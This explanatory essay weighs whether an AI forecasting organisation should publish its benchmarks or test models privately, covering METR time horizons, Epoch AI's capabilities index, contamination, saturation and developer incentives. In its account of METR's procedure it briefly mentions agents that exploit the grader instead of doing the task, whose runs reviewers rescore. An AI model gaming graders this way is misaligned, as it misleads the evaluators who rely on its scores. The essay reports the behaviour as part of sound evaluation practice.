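# Whether an AI forecasting organisation should publish its benchmark or keep it private and test models in-house

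## What a forecasting organisation needs from a benchmark, and what it can choose to release

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people mostly use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions in chemistry or mathematics, or practical work such as repairing software or carrying out a piece of research. A forecasting organisation, which measures AI capabilities over time to predict how they will develop, also needs benchmarks and sometimes builds its own. It must then decide how much of the test to release. Publishing everything lets anyone run the test and check the results, but the questions may end up in the data that developers use to train their next models. If the organisation keeps the test private, it has to do the testing itself, and outsiders have to trust its scores.

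Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that tracks AI capabilities over time and forecasts AI's impact on the economy and the world (*Making sense of AI*). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has mainly measured what AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, can do. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters about AI and other high-stakes subjects (*About FRI*).

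### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a set of items, each a question or task with either its answer or a grader, usually a program, that decides whether a response succeeds. GPQA Diamond, one of the two benchmarks with which Epoch AI (2024) opened its public results hub, has items in a simple format: PhD-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Epoch AI's software writes each question and its options into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks for reasoning before the answer. It sends the prompt through an API, the interface that outside testers use to send items to a model on its developer's servers, and receives the model's output the same way. The grader looks for a line of the form "Answer: C" and gives one point if the letter matches the key. The score is the share of points won. Since a model can answer the same question differently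 each time, Epoch AI runs the test 16 times for most models and reports the mean with a standard error.

Small choices in how a test is run and scored change a model's result. A model that picks the right option but writes it in the wrong form gets no credit, which is how one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on a test where blind guessing earns 25%. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is).

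Agents are more complicated to test. METR's items are mostly tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model attempts them inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. One example is Claude Code, a coding program that lets a model read files, run commands and try again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff first try the new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the grader instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least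 one to two weeks.

The result is a length of time. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying people to attempt it, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and the fit gives *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *β* determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

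### Scores that a forecaster can use

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that benchmarks guide decisions about which models to deploy. A buyer making that decision wants to know which of the models now on sale works best for its tasks, budget and tools. It has little use for a 2023 model's score, and it can switch to a new benchmark at any time, provided all the current candidates have been tested on it.

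Forecasters need a benchmark's old scores as much as its new ones, because they base their forecasts on the difference between them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in 21 months. Some forecasters also predict future results on the benchmark itself. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave even odds that some model would reach eight hours by 2030. That forecast can be checked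 only if someone is still running a comparable test by then.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the observations are comparable and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument. Its author set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions.

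In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. This made the trend line less steep and so lengthened the doubling time, which a uniform cut would have left unchanged. METR could correct the whole series by refitting the results it had kept from old runs. A change in the tasks would have been harder to undo, because METR would have had to run the old models again, which would have been possible only if their developers still offered them.

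A forecasting organisation also needs scores close to each model's best performance. Getting those scores is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools and scaffolds, repeated attempts, and more spending. A simple example is giving a larger token budget to a model that ran out halfway through a task. Default settings may be enough for a buyer, but not for a forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do something, because someone with better tools may already have got further. If horizons double every seven months, a test that captures only half of a model's true horizon makes the model look seven months behind its real position. If the test halved every model's horizon, the slope of the trend would still be correct. The error is more damaging when the shortfall varies between models, for example because testers have had years to learn how old models behave and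 only a week with the new one.

The two needs conflict to some degree. Identical settings make scores easy to compare but may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI leans toward uniform settings on its question-and-answer benchmarks, using an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question) and each model's default temperature. METR ran most earlier models in one scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR now chooses among several scaffolds for each new model.

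### Contamination, training toward the test and saturation

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older set. Contamination is a problem for forecasters because it can build up over time. If later models have seen the items and earlier ones had not, scores rise faster than ability does.

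Developers can also train toward a test by improving a model on material chosen because it resembles the benchmark, without necessarily using any of the benchmark's items. For example, a company might buy thousands of new competition problems to raise its score on a competition-mathematics test. Some of the gain is real, because the model gets better at that kind of problem, but the score becomes a weaker measure of general mathematical ability, which may be what the forecaster wanted to measure. Training toward a test can be hard to distinguish from contamination. Epoch AI warns that developers have fine-tuned many models on mathematical content that may overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems.

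One defence is a held-out set, a group of items kept from model developers and the public to serve as an unseen test. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants feedback on one set of data while they work and bases the final ranking on another that they never see.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is saturated or close to it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists multiple frontier models with scores above 90 and finds no MMLU score in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The missing scores are weaker evidence of saturation than the high ones, because a developer may drop a benchmark for reasons of cost or publicity.

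Akhtar and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, then compute an index, exp(−*R*²). A gap half the size of its standard error gives an index of 0.78, and they count 0.7 or higher as high saturation. By that rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were highly saturated. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than that count. Their formula uses the square root of the number of items where the textbook formula uses the number itself, which enlarges the standard error and so raises the index. When they used the number itself, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

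When a benchmark saturates, a buyer can move to a harder test, but a forecaster who does so loses a continuous series of scores. Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. METR's is close to its limit, since it contains no task longer than 30 hours and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link one test to the next. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty score and a number for how quickly it saturates. Capability and difficulty share a scale, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this to 41 benchmarks. The method depends on overlap, so someone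 must be able to run the older models on the newer test, or the newer models on the older one.

### Content and design

"Publishing a benchmark" can mean releasing its content, its design, or both, a distinction that Truong and colleagues draw. The content consists of the questions, the answers, the rule for matching an output to an answer, and the procedure for combining marks into one score. The design is the account of what the benchmark should measure, how it does so, and why anyone should believe that the score measures it. For the SAT, the American college admissions test, the College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

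Scoring rules are easy to misclassify. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, constantly receives new prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. But its ranking formula is public and fixed, and Truong and colleagues class that formula as content because developers can tune their models to it.

An organisation can also release results without releasing the test items. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data and keeps most of its tasks private, so outsiders can refit the curves but cannot check whether a given task was fair or its grader correct.

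### The range of choices

The table concerns content only; an organisation can publish its design under any of these arrangements.

| What the organisation does | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who runs the models | Who can check the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everything public | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone with access to the model and the money to run it |
| Publishes the questions and hides the answers | Anyone | The organisation | Anyone; the organisation grades the outputs | Outsiders can reproduce the outputs but not the grading |
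| Publishes a sample and keeps a held-out set | Anyone for the sample; the organisation for the rest | Anyone for the sample; the organisation for the rest | Anyone on the sample; the organisation on the rest | Outsiders for the sample; the organisation for the rest |
| Keeps everything private and tests in-house | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, and any auditor it admits |
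| Keeps the test private but shares it with a funder or laboratory | The organisation and its partner | The organisation, and the partner if their agreement says so | The organisation; the partner can also test its own models | The organisation and, as far as its access goes, the partner |

HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, comes close to the first arrangement because it publishes nearly all of its prompts, outputs and scoring scripts. An organisation that hides the answers scores everyone else's runs, although in ForecastBench, as Epoch AI points out, the answers do not yet exist when the models respond. METR's suite mixes public and private tasks. METR has published the statements and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks, about 15%, and asks that nobody train on them. The public tasks include all five of the suite's machine-learning research tasks but only one of its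 66 shortest tasks, and METR's headline figure combines public and private tasks. The data company Scale AI runs the tests for its SEAL leaderboards itself, using unpublished test sets. FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, falls under the shared arrangement, as Epoch AI's director explains in *What is Epoch?* (2025).

Even a benchmark that is "private" in the table's second column can be exposed to model developers. To test a model on a developer's servers, the organisation must send the full text of every question, which the developer could log. For models with downloadable weights, METR looks for a hosting company that supports zero data retention, meaning the host keeps no copy of the tasks, and it requires this for its private tasks.

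## The case for publishing the benchmark

People who favour full publication object that a hidden test gives an advantage to whoever has seen it and prevents everyone else from examining the results. They want anyone to be able to reproduce a score and build on a test, and they would deal with contamination by continually adding and changing items. Truong and colleagues describe this view, though they prefer to keep the content private and make the design public. Publishing could let outsiders check a forecasting organisation's scores, test more models, find better ways to run them, and continue the measurements if the organisation stops.

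### Checking a score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that HELM's software is open source, so a reader who doubts a result can install it and repeat the run with the same test and model using a few commands. The software then displays each prompt and response on a web page.

The Stanford team built HELM partly because earlier results were hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) notes that some published scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, came from models with extra training for the task, while others came from models that were only prompted. Prompt details alone could move one model's accuracy on one test from 30% to 80%. The team therefore released every prompt and response from its own runs.

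Epoch AI does something similar for tests whose questions are already public. It publishes task definitions (the code that sets the prompt and the scoring rule) for five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. For most of the tests it runs, readers can also open a log with every exchange between the software and the model, the score for each answer and the number of tokens used. A log would show, for example, the formatting errors behind Yi-34B-Chat's low score on GPQA Diamond. Visitors must first solve a CAPTCHA, which keeps out bots that collect text for training. But Epoch AI withholds the MATH Level 5 logs because of copyright discussions, and it says its published code is the same as, or extremely close to, the code it ran.

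Outsiders need the test items to rerun a benchmark. They usually need them to inspect failures too, because each log contains the question. Epoch AI opens its FrontierMath logs for only ten public problems. The code and settings can be public while the items stay private, and FrontierMath's task definition is public, but these only let outsiders check the procedure. A model's published responses remain useful after its developer withdraws it and nobody can run it again.

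A successful rerun confirms that the same items and settings produce the same score, but not whether the model saw the items in training. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had a limited understanding of how contaminated the 30 models they tested were.

### More scores than one organisation can pay for

Once a benchmark is public, developers and academics can run it at their own expense. Epoch AI relies on outside results for some benchmarks because running them itself would be "prohibitively expensive". Developers can also run a public benchmark on models that the forecaster cannot access. Epoch AI, for example, has no results of its own for models that developers use only internally, such as PaLM and Gopher.

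The Epoch Capabilities Index depends heavily on such results. It includes 59 benchmarks according to *Included benchmarks*, a list generated from the index's configuration, though Epoch AI's overview of the index counts 41. Of the 59, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes scores for the other 14 from developers' reports.

To combine the scores, Ho and colleagues assume that the result of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

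$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI first puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, with random guessing at 0, so 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 0.5. If a model was tested in several settings, Epoch AI keeps its highest score on each benchmark. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores. A program then adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set one by giving WinoGrande, an older commonsense test,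 a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

In the paper's fit, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, where both models are near the top of the curve. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%. The same difference in capability produces a much larger difference in scores on the harder test, so the index needs tests at many levels of difficulty.

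It also needs models that have taken several benchmarks. Suppose one group of models had taken only old tests and another only new ones. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty in the second group would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so we could not tell from the scores how far ahead the newer models were. Connecting the two groups would require some models with results on both sets of tests. In practice, the overlap is limited. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. When Epoch AI kept only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others, 15 remained.

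The formula fits benchmarks with more scores better. On average it explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40, although heavily used benchmarks may differ in other ways too.

None of this arithmetic uses the items. The index includes METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, whose items are mostly private, because their makers publish scores. Ho and colleagues wanted results for individual questions and could not get them for many benchmarks, but an organisation can release a table of passes and failures without releasing the questions. Publishing the items allows other people to produce scores. The best evidence for this is the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, including MMLU and the school-mathematics test GSM8K, because developers ran them on their own models. The 32 leaderboards are weaker evidence, because the maker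 of a benchmark may run the models itself, as METR does.

Publishing a test does not mean that people will run it on every model. Liang and colleagues report that before HELM, language models had results on an average of fewer than three of its 16 core scenarios (17.9%). A scenario is a task in a particular subject area and language. Several scenarios had no earlier results, and the original papers on two major models, T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no evaluation datasets in common. The Stanford team raised the average to 96.0% by running 30 models itself on a fixed list of tests. That took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in API fees and about 19,500 GPU hours.

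Outside scores also vary in quality. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their flattering results, and it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the bias. Different teams also often use different scaffolds. The quality of scores can matter for forecasting. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. Raising the noise in the scores from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations where none had occurred. Extra scores would be of limited help to a forecaster if they were much noisier than its own.

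Publishing code has separate benefits. The index's code is public, so Anthropic could reuse the method without access to any private test items. Anthropic (2026) mentions its own internal version in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. A third-party summary titled *Epoch AI* describes that version as covering hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because it shares too few tests with the public data to put both on the same scale.

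### More people looking for a model's best performance

One organisation can try only so many prompts, tools and scaffolds. If the items are public, hundreds of teams can try their own, and a single success is enough to show that the model can do more than earlier scores suggested. Liang and colleagues gave every model simple, generic prompts to make the results comparable. They expected more elaborate prompting to produce higher scores and left that search to future work.

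On FrontierMath, for example, a second team got a higher score. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at its high setting solved over 32% of the problems when it could use Python, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. OpenAI had access to many of the problems because it had commissioned them. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from the scaffold, but a forecaster with only the lower figure might have badly underestimated the model.

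Outside teams are likely to put more effort into a popular new model than into an obscure or outdated one, so the popular model's score may come closer to its true maximum. Because the index keeps only the highest score from several settings, a frequently tested model also has more chances of a lucky result. A team that tries hundreds of scaffolds on the same public items may end up with one that suits those items but helps little elsewhere. That would inflate the score even if the model had never seen the test in training.

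Outsiders do not need the whole benchmark to search for a better scaffold. An organisation could publish a sample, invite people to submit scaffolds, and run the best of them on the private items itself. The sample would have to resemble the rest of the benchmark closely enough for improvements to carry over. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn why a scaffold failed on the private items, since they could not read those runs.

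### A test that can outlast its maker

Forecasts can run for decades, while research organisations may lose their funding or staff much sooner. If the benchmark is public, another team can take over and test models that the first team missed. It can test models with downloadable weights years later, but it has less time to test models available only through an API.

For example, volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The code and leaderboards remain online, and the volunteers accept some contributions, such as support for notable new models, but they will not add new features or new leaderboard results. Anyone may copy the software and continue the work under its open licence, provided they do not claim Stanford's endorsement. A successor would have to pay for testing and adapt if developers withdrew models or changed their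 APIs in ways that broke the software, as the policy warns they may.

The tests have therefore survived, but the official series of scores has stopped. If a private benchmark lost its staff in the same way, outsiders could not start a replacement series on the same items. An organisation could reduce that risk by arranging to publish the items, or transfer them to another institution, if it closed.

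Others had already extended HELM before Stanford scaled back its work. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), a collaboration with the company Arabic.AI, used HELM's framework to test models on seven established Arabic-language benchmarks. Yifan Mai was one of HELM's original authors, so the project is better evidence that the framework can be adapted than that outsiders will maintain it.

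Old public benchmarks also help extend a series back in time. Epoch AI added a group of them to its index using results from developers' reports, which gave the index a wider range of difficulty. The index still leaves out models released before 2023 because they have too few scores.

### The cost of replacing items

The usual answer to contamination is to keep writing new questions. A new set can cleanly measure models whose developers finished collecting training data before it came out. Later models may have seen it, so a forecaster who always wants unseen questions has to produce a new set for each round of models. How practical this is depends on how much each question costs to produce.

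FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how expensive items can be. Scientific American reports that each problem OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve would earn its author $7,500. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* records 50 problems in Tier 4, so rewards at that rate for all of them would total $375,000. This excludes staff, checking and a two-day meeting at which several dozen mathematicians finalised the problems, with what Epoch AI called a "generous stipend" for travel. By comparison, HELM's API fees for its entire first evaluation were about equal to five of these rewards, although models now use far more tokens on difficult tasks than they did in 2022.

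The problem writers also had to keep their problems secret while writing them. According to Scientific American, a nondisclosure agreement required them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and later learned from it. An organisation that planned to publish each set of problems would still need such precautions to keep the first round of scores uncontaminated by training data.

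Funding may be hard to find even once. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says that it approached several potential funders before OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the benchmark's core. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a smaller grant of $70,000 for a human baseline and better testing, a sum that would have paid for only nine Tier 4 rewards.

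The organisation would bear part of this expense even if it kept the benchmark private, because it must find harder items once a benchmark saturates. If a Tier 4 set would last only a year if kept private, publishing it adds little to the cost of replacement. If the set would last three years but publication meant replacing it every year, the organisation would need three sets instead of one and would pay an extra $750,000 in rewards.

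Replacing items also interrupts the series of scores, and the link between the old set and the new one is least certain when the new items are very hard. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of recent benchmarks on which few models have done well, because such scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The more often an organisation replaced its items, the more it would rely on these uncertain links.

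Replacing questions is more practical when they are cheap to produce. Programs can generate new questions from templates, and mathematics competitions need new problems every year regardless of AI. But if the organisation also publishes its question-writing program, developers can generate as much similar material as they like and train toward the test. Expert-written problems are harder to copy in bulk, but they cost thousands of dollars each.

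## The case for keeping the benchmark private and testing in-house

Keeping the questions private can spare an organisation much of the cost of replacing them. The researcher Anson Ho said on an Epoch AI podcast that some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build. Advocates of private testing care even more about whether people can trust the scores. In the strictest version of this view, as Truong and colleagues describe it, models can memorise almost unlimited amounts of text, so only secrecy keeps a test informative, and letting outsiders reproduce the results matters less. Supporters also argue that a single tester can treat all models alike and that developers behave differently when they cannot see the test. Some people also worry that releasing the tasks would help companies build more powerful AI sooner.

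### Questions that no model has seen

A model may have memorised the answer to a published problem, but it has to solve an unseen one or guess. The organisers of a discussion session at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, argued that never releasing a benchmark makes contamination "impossible by design". They proposed private tests that cover whole families of skills, with controlled conditions and a continuous supply of new questions.

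A private benchmark can still be contaminated. Developers could log questions that arrive through an API, and an unpublished question can be a textbook exercise with different numbers. Continuously adding new questions would bring back some of the cost and the breaks in the series of results that a private benchmark could otherwise avoid.

A forecaster most needs to know how fast models are improving, and using questions the models haven't seen keeps memorised answers from distorting that rate. Suppose the true ability of the best models rises from 40% to 50% over two years. If memorised answers add nothing at the start and ten points at the end, scores rise from 40% to 60%, and progress looks twice as fast as it was.

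Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark shows how a tester can look for the effects of prior knowledge. Models play Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game of which they have a lot of prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers also tried the sequel, released in 2026. On the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier (top human players win an estimated 95% of runs, against 85% in the original), so the results don't measure how much prior knowledge helped. But the model did reasonably well at a game of which it had less prior knowledge, which suggests that it was not relying on memory alone.

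METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and its rules for handling them suggest that it mainly wants to keep them out of training data. Memorising every public solution would not help a model with the private tasks, but it could still raise the model's headline result, because METR counts the public tasks too.

The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects, avoids that problem. It has 240 projects from 23 fields of work. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ten are public and only the other 230 count towards the score. This protects the score better than METR's approach but gives readers less to inspect, since ten projects can illustrate at most ten of the 23 fields. Other testers are also keeping more of their tests private. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, raised the private share of its index from 20% to 45% in two updates,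 according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

### The same conditions for every model

Developers who run a public test choose their own settings, which can make the results hard to compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a score 5.5 percentage points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score was for its "xhigh" reasoning setting and covered all 122 tasks. Fable's was for its maximum setting and covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on those 113 tasks, including the other nine could have raised or lowered its overall score by up to 3.7 points. An independent tester would also have had to decide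 how to count the nine tasks, but it could have applied one rule to both models.

A tester can also prevent developers from reporting only their best results. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest result. If all 27 were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of two points, the highest score would, on average, be about four points too high through luck alone. Chatbot Arena is independent of Meta, so an outside tester is not enough if the developer can choose which results appear. The tester has to publish every result or decide in advance which version counts.

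In-house testing doesn't require secret questions. Epoch AI, for example, runs GPQA Diamond, a public test, under its own settings. Secrecy does stop developers from adapting a scaffold to particular questions, and it means that only one set of scores is in circulation. But if the tester's settings suit one model badly, nobody else can run the test and find out.

### How developers respond to a hidden test

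A benchmark can influence the models it measures. The organisation chooses the test, and developers then decide how much effort to put into scoring well on it. A high score can bring them attention and investment, and a poor grade on a safety test can hurt them. Economists and computer scientists have studied similar situations, in which one party sets the rules for a reward and another works out how to earn it.

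*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, studies what happens when people do not know how much each measure of their performance will count. As Truong and colleagues summarise it, the party that sets the reward announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, which gives the other party a reason to divide its effort between the measures.

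In a simple example, a developer has ten months to improve a model before a test of mathematics and coding. Each month spent on mathematics raises the mathematics score by three points, and each month spent on coding raises the coding score by two. The developer knows these rates, but the testing organisation does not.

| Months on mathematics and coding | Gain in mathematics | Gain in coding | Reward if both subjects count equally | Reward if a coin toss picks one subject |
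|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 or 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 18 | 8 | 13 | 18 or 8 |
| 4 and 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 either way |

If the organisation announces that mathematics and coding count equally, the developer spends all ten months on mathematics. The combined score rises by 15 points, although the model is no better at coding. A forecaster who took that score as a measure of general ability would be misled.

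Now the organisation says that it will toss a coin after the model is finished and count only one subject. In every row, the average reward is the same as before. A developer that cares only about the average will therefore still choose mathematics. The coin toss makes a difference only if the developer dislikes risk. We can represent that dislike by valuing each reward at its square root, so that 16 points are worth only twice as much as four. If *m* is the number of months spent on mathematics, the developer then tries to maximise

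$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3m}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(10-m)}$$

The best choice is *m* = 6, with a value of 3.54, compared with 2.74 for spending all ten months on mathematics and 3.46 for the even result in the last row. The developer still favours mathematics but now also spends four months on coding.

The case for secrecy also depends on the organisation not knowing how fast the developer could improve in each subject. If it knew, it could publish weights of 40% for mathematics and 60% for coding. A month on either subject would then earn 1.2 points, and the developer would gain nothing by neglecting coding. Truong and colleagues report that random weights can beat the best transparent scheme when the party being tested dislikes risk and knows more about its own strengths than the tester does. Real organisations may have other options that don't require secrecy. In the example, if the organisation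 announced that only the lower of the two scores would count, the developer would spend four months on mathematics and six on coding.

Keeping a benchmark's questions private is similar to hiding scoring weights, because a benchmark gives some weight to the questions on it and none to the others a model might face. A developer that sees only geometry on a mathematics test will prepare for geometry, but one that knows only that the test contains hard mathematics has to prepare more broadly.

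*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules that accept or reject people who can pay to look better. According to Truong and colleagues, it defines a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what people spend to look better, and shows that the most efficient rule must include some randomness.

Suppose a $10 million contract goes to any model scoring at least 70, and each extra point of test preparation costs $500,000. A developer whose model would score 65 can spend $2.5 million to gain five points and win the contract. If the chance of winning instead rises gradually, from zero at 45 points to certainty at 95, each extra point adds two percentage points to that chance. This is worth $200,000, less than the $500,000 it costs, so the developer does not prepare. The gradual rule also leads to mistakes, because a model that scores 75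 without any preparation now loses the contract 40% of the time.

Truong and colleagues compare this to a hidden test set that keeps changing, so the same model might get a different score each time. The comparison works best where a cutoff matters, such as first place on a leaderboard. If the reward rises steadily with every point, noise leaves the average gain from preparation unchanged. Noise also makes forecasting harder. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, noisier scores delayed detection of a change in the pace of AI progress. Using many questions would reduce the noise, but it would also reduce some of the uncertainty that discourages preparation. Braverman and Garg themselves doubted that anyone could rely on secrecy, because "some information is bound to leak over time".

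Publishing a test can work better when preparing for it makes models more useful. For example, a hospital might publish a test of whether models notice dangerous drug combinations so that developers will train for it. Truong and colleagues accept that the case for hiding a test depends on whether developers are gaming it or improving their models.

Unlike the hospital, a forecaster wants to know how fast AI is progressing, so training toward the test is a problem for it even when the improvement is real. The economic models fit this case imperfectly because they assume that whoever sets the reward wants to encourage useful work, whereas a forecaster would prefer that developers ignore its test. If a benchmark is so obscure that nobody gains from a high score, developers have little reason to prepare for it, and keeping it private does less good.

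### Whether releasing tasks speeds up AI development

In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether measuring AI capabilities does more good than harm (EV stands for expected value). The benefits listed in the post are better forecasts, tools for verifying international treaties, earlier warnings, and a clearer idea of which defences to build. The main harm listed is faster AI development. Charlie_Guthmann also wondered whether the United States and China wanted to coordinate at all, and whether a test score could create much political pressure.

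One commenter, MichaelDickens, called faster development "the biggest con by far" and suggested that benchmarks could cause it by making progress more visible, which attracts investment, and by helping companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Another, NickLaing, added that a clear target encourages companies to compete for first place. NickLaing thought benchmarking was probably harmful overall unless it contributed to a slowdown or a policy change, which seemed unlikely. Both doubted that a benchmark result would ever serve as an alarm. MichaelDickens pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had released models even after finding that the models might have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

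The discussion was about benchmarking in general, and much of it applies equally to private tests, because investors and competing companies respond to published scores whether or not they can read the questions. An organisation worried mainly about those effects would have to withhold its scores as well as its questions, and then its measurements could not inform the public.

If a forecaster releases tasks with an automatic grader, a developer can have a model attempt them thousands of times and train the model on the attempts that succeed. The developer can also use released tasks to compare different versions of a model during development. The forecaster can prevent both uses by keeping its tasks private.

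Developers already have their own tests, though. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test built from projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI also has LifeVal, a test of difficult everyday tasks, and Anthropic uses its own tests in its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another suite would probably add little for these companies unless it covered a skill that their tests miss. It could help smaller developers more, because they may not be able to afford to build their own.

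There is some evidence that developers use known benchmarks as training targets. Turing sells training material, and its page *Business, law, and finance* advertises expert-built tasks "to hillclimb on key benchmarks", which means improving a model's scores step by step. This suggests that Turing sees demand for such material, although an advertisement cannot show how much the material helps. Makers of such material would not necessarily need a benchmark's actual items, since a description and a few examples might be enough to imitate it.

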